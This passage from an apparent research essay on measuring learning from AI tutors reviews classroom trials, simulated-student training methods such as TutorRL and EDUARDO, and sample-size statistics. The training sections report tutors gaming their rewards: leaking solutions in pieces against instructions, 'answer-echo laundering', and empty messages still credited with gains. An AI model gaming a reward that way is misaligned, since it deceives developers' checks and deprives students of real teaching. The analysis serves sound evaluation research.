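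After ChatGPT's release, students began to spend less time on word problems. By late 2025, that time had fallen by 31% among high school students and 27% among college students, while time spent on graphing problems hardly changed. On supervised college placement tests, the share of these word problems that students got right fell from about 80% to about 60%, but their results on graphing problems did not decline.

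The fall from 80% to 60% is a 25% reduction in the share of correct answers. FutureEd describes it as a reduction of roughly 25% in the odds of a correct answer, but the odds fell by over 60%, from 4:1 to 1.5:1.

The graphing problems serve as a comparison, like the never-users in the Chinese study. School closures during the pandemic or weaker teaching should have affected both types of problem. A decline in reading could have affected word problems more, but it wouldn't explain why students got more of them right when unsupervised. AI is therefore the most likely cause, although the researchers couldn't see whether anyone used it, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. The study also doesn't compare students after a fixed retention interval, so it provides little evidence of how fast they forget.

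### A tutor for a whole semester

A trial at the University of Maryland used random assignment over a longer period. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) followed 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors through the autumn semester of 2025. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that half the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI tutor to their courses. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and used course materials that the instructors selected.

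Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor than in sections of the same course without it. Across all courses the difference was 0.29, with weaker statistical support. But a course grade isn't a withdrawal test, because it may include homework and participation. Students with the tutor took part less in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments (by 0.90 standard deviations), so some may have got lower grades because they handed in less work, regardless of how much they understood. With only 30 instructors, a few strict markers could also have affected the results.

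The trial compared courses with the tutor to courses without it, where students could presumably still use ChatGPT. It therefore measured the effect of adding an official tutor rather than the effect of AI in general. In the survey, tutor users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

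Barshay contrasts this with a study of Goblins, an AI tutor that 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona could use for a school year. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end mathematics test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Teachers decided which students got which problems, but nobody assigned students to Goblins at random, so those who used it more may have been more motivated.

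### Why the results differ

| Study | Delay | What the comparison group did | Who controlled study time | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofman | 3 days | Took notes | Teachers | Lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | 1 week | Used the web and a library | Researchers | 3.9 points higher |
| Barcaui | 45 days | Studied without a chatbot | Students | 11 points lower |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Use continued | Never used AI | Mostly students | 20% lower on monthly exams |
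| Liu and colleagues (Maryland) | Use continued | Took courses without the tutor | Mostly students | 0.37 standard deviations lower |

The delay alone doesn't explain these results, since students who used AI did worse after three days and better after a week. Study time fits the results better. Students at Middlebury couldn't go home early, so they could use any time AI saved them on writing to read. The Brazilian and Chinese students used AI to finish sooner.

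This explanation doesn't fit the English experiment, which took place in supervised lessons. The choice of comparison condition probably mattered more there. Note-taking is a well-tested way to learn from a text, while the Middlebury control group had to search for information and write an essay on their own. If Contractor and Reyes had compared ChatGPT with a good set of study exercises, the gain might have disappeared.

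The tests also measured different things. A chatbot that is good at explaining gene editing prepares students for questions about it, but good explanations won't help much on a history test that covers only what was in the passage. In mathematics, students also need practice at carrying out the method.

These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in many ways at once. To test the explanation about study time, researchers could randomly give half the students AI, then randomly choose half of each group to stop when they liked and have the rest stay for the full session. If AI lowered later scores only among students who could leave early, lost study time would be the main cause.

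Randomised experiments do not generally show large losses. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). They note that many experiments test specially designed tutors, which students may not choose on their own.

A Stanford University review published in November 2026 covers 52 papers on AI's causal effects, up from 20 in March. According to the news site EdexLive, the review concluded that students who have AI do their work may struggle later without it. Results were better, though inconsistent, when students used AI for explanations, practice or feedback. The reviewers found too little evidence to say whether any gains last. They warn against applying the results to schools in general, because only five of the newly added studies of student tools took place in American schools.

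### The cost of waiting

The longer researchers wait, the harder it is to bring everyone back. The Middlebury study lost only 3% of its students in a week, after offering $5 for attending one session and $50 for both. The health-claims study lost 14% in about eight days, and the Barcaui study lost 29% in 45 days.

Drop-out could easily have affected the size of the 11-point gap in Barcaui's study, though it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Weak students might have left one group and strong students the other, even though about the same number left each. The paper takes the similar numbers as a sign that leaving was unrelated to ChatGPT. If the missing students in both groups would have averaged 60%, the gap would shrink to about 8 points. If the missing students from the other group would have averaged 50%, the missing ChatGPT users would have needed to average about 77% for the gap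 to vanish, which seems unlikely.

Students can also go missing from school records. Strömberg and colleagues had each student's past results only from the school they attended in June 2025. Some students go to vocational schools because of their Zhongkao results, so those whose marks fell far enough may be absent from the data on older students. That would make the fall in older students' marks look smaller than it was.

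Waiting also gives other influences more time to act. Only 5% of the Middlebury students looked anything up between sessions, but over a year students take new courses, find tutors and forget the experiment. This makes scores noisier even in a randomised study. A bigger problem is that the comparison group may start using AI. In the Chinese county, the share of students using AI rose from almost zero to 80% in under three years. If researchers had randomly chosen a group of students to go without AI in 2022, most of them would probably have been using it by the end, and the study could have found little difference even if AI did great harm.

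People may also have moved on to another model by the time the results are published. Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment with GPT-4o in the spring of 2025 and were still revising the paper in October 2026. The Chinese two-year results cover students who started by mid-2023, before DeepSeek's R1 or Doubao existed.

How much this matters depends on why the assistant had its effect. If students learned less because a model taught them wrong methods, a more accurate model should reduce the harm. If they learned less because they skipped the work, a better model may make skipping it easier. In the Chinese data, the estimated loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers had adapted. Using the 2023 estimate in 2025 would have overstated the loss by more than half.

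A delay of about a week is probably the best compromise for testing a new assistant. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, two days were enough to reverse the ranking, and the Middlebury study shows that researchers can bring nearly everyone back after seven days. They could then retest a random share of participants after several months to see whether assistants that do well at one week also do well later. None of these studies compared several assistants at both delays, so it is unclear how well a one-week score predicts a later one.

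## Using a learning test to train a tutor

An assistant rewarded only for completed tasks gets no credit for what its users understand. Developers could instead test users after taking the assistant away and use the scores as the reward. Some researchers now train tutors this way, but mostly with simulated students, language models that stand in for human learners.

Training a tutor on real students' test scores would take far too long. In a typical training run in *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), there are 100 steps of 256 tutoring dialogues each, and a simulated student attempts a test problem 16 times after every dialogue. The run produces about 410,000 attempts in 10 to 12 hours, whereas the Turkish experiment tested about 1,000 students over an autumn. The tutor also changes after every step, so the next step can't start until the scores are in. If the test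 were delayed by a week, the run would take almost two years.

A simulated student can also start again from scratch, which people can't do. Macina and colleagues run 16 dialogues on each problem, and the student begins every one in the same state, so any difference in its scores comes from the tutoring or from chance.

### Testing the same problem again

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, which later work calls TutorRL. A small language model acts as the tutor and discusses a mathematics problem for up to 16 turns with a student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only the tutor is trained. The student then tries the same problem several times with the whole conversation in its context, and the share of correct answers is the main part of the tutor's reward.

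The easiest way to raise that share is to tell the student the answer. To discourage this, the researchers had another language model judge each conversation. If it found that the tutor had given away the answer or been unhelpful, they subtracted a penalty, λ:

reward = share of correct answers − λ (only if the judge objects)

Suppose the student gets 90% right after being told the answer and 60% right after good hints. With no penalty, telling scores 0.9 and hinting scores 0.6. A penalty of 0.2 for telling lowers its score to 0.7, still above 0.6. A penalty of 0.75 lowers it to 0.15, well below the score for hinting.

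These are some of the results on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate | Dialogues giving away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training on the student's test results made the tutor give away the solution three times as often. It also produced the largest rise in the student's scores, so a developer choosing by scores alone would have picked the worst tutor in the table. Tutors trained with little or no penalty sometimes gave the answer in pieces, for instance by asking "2+3=?", even when their instructions forbade it.

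The penalty works, but developers have to find the right size by trial and error. A larger penalty doesn't always stop more solutions from being given away, since the tutor trained with λ = 1 gave away more than the one trained with λ = 0.75. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test of transfer would measure learning better, and that they had not tried their tutors on real students.

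### Hiding the tutor's words

Macina, who also worked on TutorRL, and his colleagues designed a new method, EDUARDO, so that telling would no longer raise the score. It works as follows:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model, rewrites each problem with new numbers or a new story but the same method of solution. It then solves the variant without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers keep the variant only if the answers match. This produced 8,671 pairs of problems.
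2. The student, the same Llama model as in TutorRL, attempts the variant 16 times before any tutoring.
3. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem for up to 22 turns. The tutor doesn't see the variant and has to solve the original problem itself.
4. The software replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" but keeps the student's own messages.
5. The student attempts the variant 16 more times, with only this masked conversation to refer to.
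6. The software calculates the student's gain and checks whether the dialogue meets two pass/fail conditions.

In one pair, the original problem says that m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and asks for m² − 2m + 1. Since m² − 2m equals 7, the answer is 8. The variant says that r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and asks for r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. Knowing the first answer doesn't help with the variant. If the tutor explains the substitution and the student replies "OK", the masked conversation doesn't help either. But if the student writes "m² − 2m is 7, so I add 1", that line remains in the masked conversation during the test.

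The reward uses the normalised learning gain, which is the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If the student solves the variant 25% of the time before tutoring and 55% afterwards, the gain is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. (These percentages are illustrative, since sixteen attempts can't give exactly 55%.) A student who goes from 70% to 82% also gains 0.40, because 12 points is 40% of the 30 still available. Dividing by the room for improvement keeps problems the student already finds easy from counting for less just because their scores can't rise much. If the score falls, EDUARDO uses the plain difference, so going from 55% to 25% gives −0.30.

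A language model judges the two pass/fail conditions by majority over three votes. First, the tutor's mathematics must be correct, with no student mistake left uncorrected at the end. Second, the tutor must not give away the solution. It fails if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole path so that only arithmetic remains. A giveaway phrased as a question still counts, so "what do you get when you factor out x?" gives away the solution if factoring is the key step.

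A dialogue that fails either condition scores −0.2, regardless of how much the student gained. A dialogue that passes both scores the student's gain, minus a penalty if the tutor's messages or private reasoning are too long.

### Why the tutor still gave solutions away

When Macina and colleagues trained a tutor without the two conditions, it gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% for the full method. Yet the simulated student gained almost the same amount from both tutors, 0.23 without the conditions and 0.25 with them.

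The better test removed the incentive to tell students the solution, but it didn't penalise telling. Training makes a kind of dialogue more common when it scores above the others on the same problem. Suppose one tutor reveals the solution, another draws it out with questions, and the student gains 0.24 either way. Neither dialogue scores higher, so training doesn't favour questions, and a model that already tends to give answers can keep giving them. With the pass/fail condition, telling scores −0.2 and questioning scores 0.24, a difference of 0.44.

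Telling the simulated student the solution doesn't reduce its gain, which levels off at about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it. The Turkish students who used GPT Base probably did worse because they practised less. That can't happen to the simulated student, since practice changes only the text of the conversation. EDUARDO's learning test therefore didn't show that telling is bad teaching, and the researchers had to add that judgment as a rule.

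*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another rule, which blocks any message containing the final answer. The student then retries the same problem with the accepted messages visible. The tutor gains nothing by telling the student the final answer, but it could still give partial solutions and worked steps, leave only the last line to the student and earn a reward. EDUARDO's judge would fail that dialogue for laying out the complete path.

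How often a tutor is found to give away solutions also depends on the judge. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the untrained model in their table, gave away solutions in 29% of dialogues. Macina and colleagues reported 93% for the same model, on what appear to be mostly the same problems. The two papers used different instructions and different judges, so their rates aren't comparable.

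### Removing one part at a time

The researchers trained versions of their smallest tutor that each lacked one part of EDUARDO, to find out what each part contributes. They also tested the tutors by having them reply partway through recorded conversations between human teachers and simulated students. A separate scoring model compared each reply with the human teacher's.

| Version | Simulated gain | Solution handed over | Reply preferred to the teacher's |
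|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No pass/fail conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| No masking | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Testing the student on a variant of the problem seems to matter even when the other parts are in place. Without the variant, the tutor gave away more solutions and had the lowest preference rate. A student who copies the answer to the original problem into its own message can still use it when retaking that problem, so the tutor is again rewarded for giving the answer, despite the masking.

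The 13% in the last row doesn't show that masking encourages telling. In that version, 27% of the tutor's messages reached the student empty because its private reasoning had used up the space, and 40% of dialogues broke off early. The untrained model's handover rate isn't a usable baseline, because even more of its messages (70%) were empty and an empty message can't reveal anything. We therefore can't tell whether training without the conditions made the small tutor tell more often or merely failed to stop it.

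Macina and colleagues ran each version only once, at one model size, and tested one saved copy. Two runs of the same method can produce different tutors, and the published confidence intervals cover only variation between problems. The gap between 61% and 31% is large enough that the pass/fail conditions probably caused much of it. The smaller differences are less certain. On a second set of conversations, from Eedi, 74% of replies from the version without the conditions were preferred to the teacher's, compared with 72% for the full method.

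The simulated gain hardly distinguishes good tutors from bad ones. Most of the competent tutors scored between 0.19 and 0.29. The smallest EDUARDO tutor scored 0.25, above the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.21, even though it gave away solutions in 31% of dialogues and Gemini did so in only 5%. Unlike Gemini, the EDUARDO tutor had trained on the simulated student. Macina and colleagues therefore base their claims about teaching quality on other benchmarks. Their largest tutor does very well on those, but the scores come from language models rather than from anyone learning mathematics.

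### Ways to raise the score without teaching

A tutor can learn to exploit any gap between the test and real learning. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it. The repetition is in the student's own message, so the masking doesn't remove it. They call this "answer-echo laundering", and the judge now fails tutors that dictate what the student should write.

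Some tutors sent messages with no content and were still credited with the gain, because the student writes out its reasoning during the dialogue, which helps it on the test even if the tutor contributes nothing. Two tutors that gave the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14 when all their words were hidden. Much of the measured gain therefore comes from the student's own attempts.

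EDUARDO compares the student after tutoring with the same student before it, so it has the same comparator problem as a study that compares practice with no practice. To measure what the tutor adds, researchers could subtract the gain of a student that writes as many messages but gets only "go on" in reply. A tutor that contributes nothing to the gain would then score about zero.

The variants also keep the original method by design, so a student who has written out every step for m can repeat them for r without knowing why they work. A harder test would include problems that look the same but need a different method. If students had to find m² + 2m + 1 instead, the known value of m² − 2m would no longer be enough to answer, and they would have to solve the equation. None of the example pairs in the paper changes the method in this way.

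EDUARDO does prevent the tutor from lowering the student's starting score to be rewarded for the recovery, because the student takes the first test before it meets the tutor. A company that rewarded an assistant for real users' progress would have to worry about this, and also about drop-out. If weak users skip the final test after a discouraging session, the average score of the remaining users goes up, and training could reinforce whatever discouraged the others.

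### A student with no lasting memory

The student in EDUARDO is frozen, meaning that its parameters never change, so unlike a person, it keeps nothing from a dialogue except the text it wrote. The final test is like an exam where students can consult their own notes but remember nothing else. Adding a retention interval before the test would not change the results, because the student would still have the same notes.

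Assistants' effects on people often involve traits and behavior that this simulated student lacks. It can't get bored, skip a problem or finish its homework early to have free time. Liu and colleagues thought quick answers might distort people's sense of how long a problem should take, which this student also lacks. Macina and colleagues mention that language models don't have human working memory, emotions or the misconceptions children have as they develop.

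Each training dialogue also covers only one problem, so EDUARDO does not measure benefits that appear over several later problems. Good teachers gradually withdraw support, for instance by asking a student to try the next problem alone, which takes time now but helps later. Although EDUARDO is meant to produce independent learners, training completely removed this behaviour from the largest tutor, which never did it in test conversations.

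A longer episode might bring the behaviour back. The tutor could help with three problems and be rewarded for how well the student solves a fourth and fifth alone. Each reward would then take longer to calculate, and it would be harder to tell which of the tutor's messages had helped. A frozen student would still carry over only its notes to the problems it solves alone.

Training increased the tutor's requests for students to justify what they had written, from 9% to 22% of its actions. The reward did not explicitly include these requests, and the increase agrees with research on self-explanation. But while explaining a step may help people notice what they hadn't understood, the simulated student may benefit because written explanations are the only thing it can still read during the test. A tutor trained under these rules would encourage long written answers even if they didn't help people,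 so the increase only weakly supports the earlier findings.

### Making simulated students more realistic

Macina and colleagues gave their student no instructions to act confused, so that its mistakes would be genuine. A language model's genuine mistakes may still differ from a thirteen-year-old's. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models imitate real pupils. They gave each model the conversation so far between a pupil and a human tutor on Eedi, then compared the model's next message with what the pupil had written.

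When GPT-4.1 simulated a pupil using instructions adapted from TutorRL, it produced the same kind of message as the real pupil, such as an answer or a question, 50% of the time. When the real pupil had made an error, it made the same one only 2% of the time. Models trained on real conversations matched the kind of message 66 to 68% of the time but still reproduced at most 8% of the errors. These scores suggest that a tutor trained on such simulated students will get little practice with the errors that pupils actually make, although a perfect match is not a reasonable target, since the same pupil might not make the same mistake twice.

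In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train simulators on records of real learners in chess, English writing and mathematics. They first train one model per subject on many learners, then adapt copies to individuals. In chess, the adapted copies predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was given that player's history to imitate.

They also measured how the simulators respond to teaching. After a player's bad move, the simulator reads a tutor's advice and chooses again. It chose the move the tutor was steering towards in 91% of cases, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. But the test scored simulators on choosing the correct move, and the data don't show what the real player would have done after reading the advice. A beginner might well misunderstand it, so a simulator that always takes good advice would get a perfect score despite being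 a poor model of most students.

Yang and colleagues then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. The main reward was how much the simulator's move improved at the same position, with the advice still in view, so in this respect the test resembles TutorRL's. Competitive chess players rated the resulting tutor against two others:

| Tutor | Advice with no misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
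|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

These are opinions from eight experts about written advice. Nobody took lessons from the tutors, so the study didn't measure learning. It also doesn't show that the more realistic student made the tutor better. The StudentSim reward included two checks that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked, one for mistakes about the board and one for teaching style. The tutor's largest advantages were in accuracy and fit, the qualities those checks reward. Its lead over the GPT-5.4 version in guidance was only 0.23 points on a five-point scale.

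Sherpa's human study has the same limit. Teachers preferred the trained tutor to the untrained one in 79.6% of comparisons, which measures what teachers like to see. Xu and colleagues report a 20.5-point improvement in simulated students. Six of the seven kinds of simulated student have a fixed preference, such as wanting a comparison of alternatives, and reject other help with a scripted reply. A tutor trained this way gets good at discovering the preference, but real students may not have one, or may learn more from help they didn't want.

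### Checking simulated gains against real ones

To rely on a simulated student, developers need to know that tutors that raise its scores more also teach people more. None of the studies above tests this, and a brief search found no study that does. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Ten measured learning in people, and only one measured transfer or delayed retention. Many of the other studies were about components and did not claim to show learning. Adak and colleagues warn that the common faults of simulated students tend to make the tutor look better than it is, for instance because the student only pretends to be confused, or because the judge and the student share biases.

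The closest thing to a check is a study of a Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave every student the same chatbot but randomised how the platform chose practice problems. Half the students got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the others, software estimated each student's starting level, ceiling and speed of learning, simulated their progress under different sequences, and chose the next problem from the sequence that performed best. After five months, the second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, partly because some dropped out or were suspected of cheating.

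The result shows that planning with a simulated learner can help real students. But this simulated learner was a few numbers. Chung and colleagues had set up the model using data from an earlier group of students, and the software kept correcting the numbers as each new student worked, whereas a frozen language model isn't corrected this way. The experiment compared two ways of choosing problems, so it doesn't show whether the simulation predicted the size of students' gains.

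Macina and colleagues already have two small tutors that would make a good test, one with the pass/fail conditions and one without. They produce almost the same simulated gain, but one gives the solution about twice as often. Researchers could randomly assign pupils to one or the other, then give everyone new problems to solve without a tutor a week later. If the simulated gain predicts real learning, the two groups should do about equally well. The Turkish results suggest that pupils whose tutor gave the solution more often would do worse.

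## What the tests cost and how noisy they are

A trial of those two small tutors might need a few dozen pupils or several hundred, depending on how much the tutors differ and how noisy the test is. The tests also vary in how long they take and how much work it is to mark them. The times in this table are rough estimates for the test alone, without the practice beforehand.

| Test | What a pass shows | How a recipe-follower could still pass | Time per person | Scoring effort | Main source of noise | Earliest useful result |
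|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal, with similar problems | The person can do the task alone | Remembers the steps | 5–30 minutes | Low | Loss of effort when the assistant goes | Same session |
| Held-out variants | The person can adapt the method | The recipe happens to fit every variant | 10–30 minutes | Low to mark, high to write | Choice of problems | Same session |
| Explanation | The person can say why the method works | Repeats the assistant's explanation | 3–10 minutes | High | Markers' judgment, writing skill | When the marking is done |
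| Error detection | The person can tell faulty work from sound work | Flags everything, or remembers the original | 20–30 minutes | Moderate, higher with diagnoses | Too few items | Same session |
| Questions about one's own work, or extending it | The person knows what they built | Remembers the wording, or starts from better work | 15–45 minutes | High, since each program needs its own questions | Differences between programs | When the work is finished |
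| Any of these after a delay | The knowledge lasted | Still remembers the recipe | A second session | Same as the test used | Drop-out, outside learning | After about a week |

### How many people a comparison needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about:

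n = 15.7 / d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the extra 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of doing so. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages.

Detecting an effect as large as the one in the Trio experiment (d = 0.74) requires 29 people per group, while detecting one as small as the loss in the Turkish exam (d = 0.2) requires 393. At the $150 that Shen and Tamkin paid each developer, participants in two-group experiments of these sizes would cost $8,700 and $117,900.

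To detect the smaller effect on a delayed test that 80% of people return for, researchers have to recruit 492 people per group, which costs $147,600 if they pay everyone in full. As Trattner points out, this number doesn't guarantee enough returners. Even if 80% is the right rate to expect, each group has nearly an even chance of ending up with fewer than the 393 it needs. In the health-claims study, 86% came back.

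People without specialist skills cost much less. Li and colleagues paid $15 an hour, so testing 786 people for an hour each would cost $11,790. But not everyone who signs up provides usable data. Before the Othello experiment, they ran a similar one with Connect Four and recruited 270 people. Only 165 finished, and 26 of those never wrote to the assistant, which left 139 to analyse.

Piloting adds to the cost too. Shen and Tamkin's four pilots involved 186 people, more than three times as many as the main experiment.

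Testing people before practice can reduce the number of participants needed, because researchers can then adjust for differences in ability. If early and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, the number needed per group falls from 393 to about 252. The reduction depends on how well the early test predicts the final one. In the Othello experiment, the early measures of skill barely predicted final scores, so adjusting for them would have made almost no difference.

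Testing several assistants or outcomes at once requires still more participants. Trattner's full design compares two AI interfaces with two comparison groups, making four comparisons. If researchers test each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive could approach 20%. They can prevent this by testing each at 1.25%, but then they need 558 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2.

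Marking also takes time. If 786 people each write one explanation, and two markers each spend three minutes on every explanation, the marking takes 79 hours. Multiple-choice questions need no marking, but they take time to write and check. In the coding-agent experiment, a language model wrote questions for each student in a minute or two. Balepur and colleagues then used software to check whether the functions and style rules in the answers existed in the student's program, and at least 99% of these questions passed. For questions about page elements, people had to check a sample of 60, and about 95% were right.

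### When scores are unreliable

A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores (their standard deviation squared) that comes from real differences between people. The rest comes from things such as lucky guesses, lapses of attention and lenient markers.

Suppose people's true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and practising with AI lowers them by 7.5 points, a true d of 0.5. On a test with a reliability of 0.6, luck widens the spread of the scores to about 19.4 points. The average gap is still 7.5 points, but the effect size shrinks:

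observed d = true d × √reliability = 0.5 × √0.6 ≈ 0.39

Two studies could report effect sizes of 0.5 and 0.39 even if the assistant did the same harm in both. Detecting the smaller effect requires 105 people per group instead of 63.

Lengthening the test is often cheaper than recruiting more people. If the new questions are as good as the old ones, doubling the number of questions would raise the reliability from 0.6 to 0.75 and reduce the number of people needed to 84 per group. At $150 a person, that saves $6,300. The gain will be smaller if people get tired and start guessing.

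High reliability doesn't make a test a good measure of understanding. A quiz on the steps of a recipe may give very consistent scores, because some people have memorised the steps and others haven't.

### Why more people can't replace more problems

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a kind of problem, not just the three or four problems in their test. Trattner, citing a 2014 paper by Westfall, Kenny and Judd, warns that collecting more answers to the same problems can't fully make up for having too few problems.

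What people learned from an assistant may help them more with some test problems than with others, even when both groups solve the same problems. For example, if an assistant explained dollar signs using a loan, its users would do unusually well on a loan table. A researcher who tested them only with a loan table would overestimate how much they had learned, however many people took the test.

Suppose practising with AI lowers scores by 6 points on average across all suitable problems, but the effect varies between problems with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a test uses four of these problems, chosen at random, the choice of problems alone gives the result a standard error of 10/√4, or 5 points. Even with a million participants, the researchers would have only about a 22% chance of detecting the average loss. With 25 problems, the standard error from this source falls to 2 points,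 and the chance of detecting the loss rises to at most about 85%.

Several of the experiments on AI assistants used very few problems. The fraction experiments ended with three test problems, and the Othello players faced two positions without help. Li and colleagues' confidence interval covers variation between players but not between positions, so a third position could easily produce a different result. In the coding-agent experiment, all 54 students built the same game.

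Researchers can add problems without making the test longer. They could write 100 variants and give each person ten at random, though writing and checking the variants would take more work.

The same principle applies to repeating an experiment. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers should use new items as well as new people, and that they often need more items than the original study had. Otherwise the second study may only confirm a peculiarity of the original items.

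### Randomising whole classes

Schools often find it easier to give an assistant to whole classes, since students in the same room could share it and a teacher can't easily run two lessons at once. But students in a class have the same teacher and hear the same questions, so their scores tend to be similar, and a second student from the same class adds less information than one from another class.

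The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variance in scores that lies between classes. If each class has m students, researchers have to multiply the number of people they need by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 students per class and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so each group needs 1,140 students, or 57 classes, instead of 393 students. With a ρ of 0.02, each group needs 543 students, or 28 classes. A school that places students in classes at random, like the one in Turkey, probably has a lower ρ than one that groups them by ability.

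Larger classes add little information. If ρ is 0.1, even an enormous class provides no more information than ten individually randomised students. The Maryland trial had 2,379 students but only 30 instructors. If ρ was 0.1 there, those students provided about as much information as 270 individually randomised students. A researcher who ignored the clustering would report a confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be.

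### Judging an assistant and judging one user

A company choosing between two assistants needs to know how well each one's users do on average, but an employer may need to know whether one particular person can check a budget. A quiz that works well for the company's comparison can still be a poor test of that person.

Take someone who has a 60% chance of answering each of 14 questions correctly, the number in the Trio quiz. Assuming the questions carry equal marks and luck on one doesn't affect another, the standard error of that person's score is:

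√(0.6 × 0.4 / 14) ≈ 0.13

On a 14-question test, the score of a person with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly has a standard error of 13 percentage points. This person would get 7 or fewer questions right about 31% of the time. If an employer set the pass mark at 10, they would pass about 28% of the time, while somebody with an 80% chance on each question would fail 13% of the time. Halving the standard error would take 56 questions.

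This kind of luck almost disappears from a group's average. With 393 people, it adds less than 1 point of error, so researchers can compare assistants with a quiz that is far too short to certify any one person.

An average effect is also weak evidence of how an assistant affected a particular user. With an effect size of 0.2, about 42% of people in the lower-scoring group score above the other group's average. Someone who scores badly after using an assistant might have done just as badly without it.

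Teachers have an advantage here because they can look at the mistakes and ask another question. Suppose a user locks both the column and the row in every cell reference, on three different spreadsheets where only one of the two should be locked. Three answers are far too few to estimate a percentage, but the repeated mistake shows which rule the user is following.

### Showing that two groups understand equally well

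Developers will often want to show that an assistant does no harm, but a result of "no significant difference" doesn't show this. With 26 people per group, as in the Trio experiment, researchers would miss a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations about 89% of the time. A company that wanted to report no significant loss could therefore run a small study.

Balepur and colleagues make this mistake in an appendix when they describe the agent users as "no less able to extend their code" than the chatbot users. Their confidence interval is consistent with the agent users being as much as 16 points worse.

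Under Trattner's rule, researchers can call two groups equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies entirely within a margin chosen beforehand. Because the interval leaves 5% at each end, this is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than the margin.

In the Othello experiment, the 90% interval for the difference between the groups in unassisted games, calculated from the published 95% interval, runs from 0.45 fewer discs for the AI group to 0.95 more. The groups are equivalent if the equivalence margin is one disc, but the result is inconclusive if it is half a disc, because the AI group's advantage could be larger than that.

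A difference of one disc is about a third of a standard deviation, which is more than the Turkish students lost, so researchers need to justify even a margin that sounds this small. If they care only about harm, they can test only for a loss. With that test, the Othello data rule out a loss of more than half a disc.

If there is truly no difference between the groups, a study needs about 17.1/margin² people in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, with the margin measured in standard deviations. That is 429 people per group for a margin of 0.2 and 1,713 per group for a margin of 0.1. At $150 a person, a study with the 0.1 margin would cost $513,900 for both groups.

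A bad test can still make two groups look equivalent. If the questions are so easy that almost everyone gets them right, the interval for the difference between the groups will be narrow and close to zero, even if one group understands much less. Researchers can check for this by including people who didn't practise, as Trattner's design does. If those people score as well as everyone else, the test isn't measuring what practice taught.

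### Whether cheaper measures predict later transfer

Developers would save a lot of money if a cheap measure could replace a delayed test on new problems, but there is little direct evidence that any can. The most detailed comparisons come from single sessions, so they show at best whether a measure predicts what people can do a few minutes later.

Self-ratings give some information about how well individuals perform. After the unassisted Othello games, players' ratings of their own success correlated at 0.41 with the number of discs they had won. In the coding-agent experiment, before students knew they would have to extend their code, they rated how easily they could do so. These ratings explained about a fifth of the variance in their scores on the extension task.

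Ratings are much less useful for comparing assistants. The Othello players who had used AI rated their unassisted games higher than the other players rated theirs (2.95 against 2.51 out of 7), but they did not play detectably better. A developer who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the AI users had learned more. A measure can therefore rank people fairly well within each group and still mislead researchers who compare the groups.

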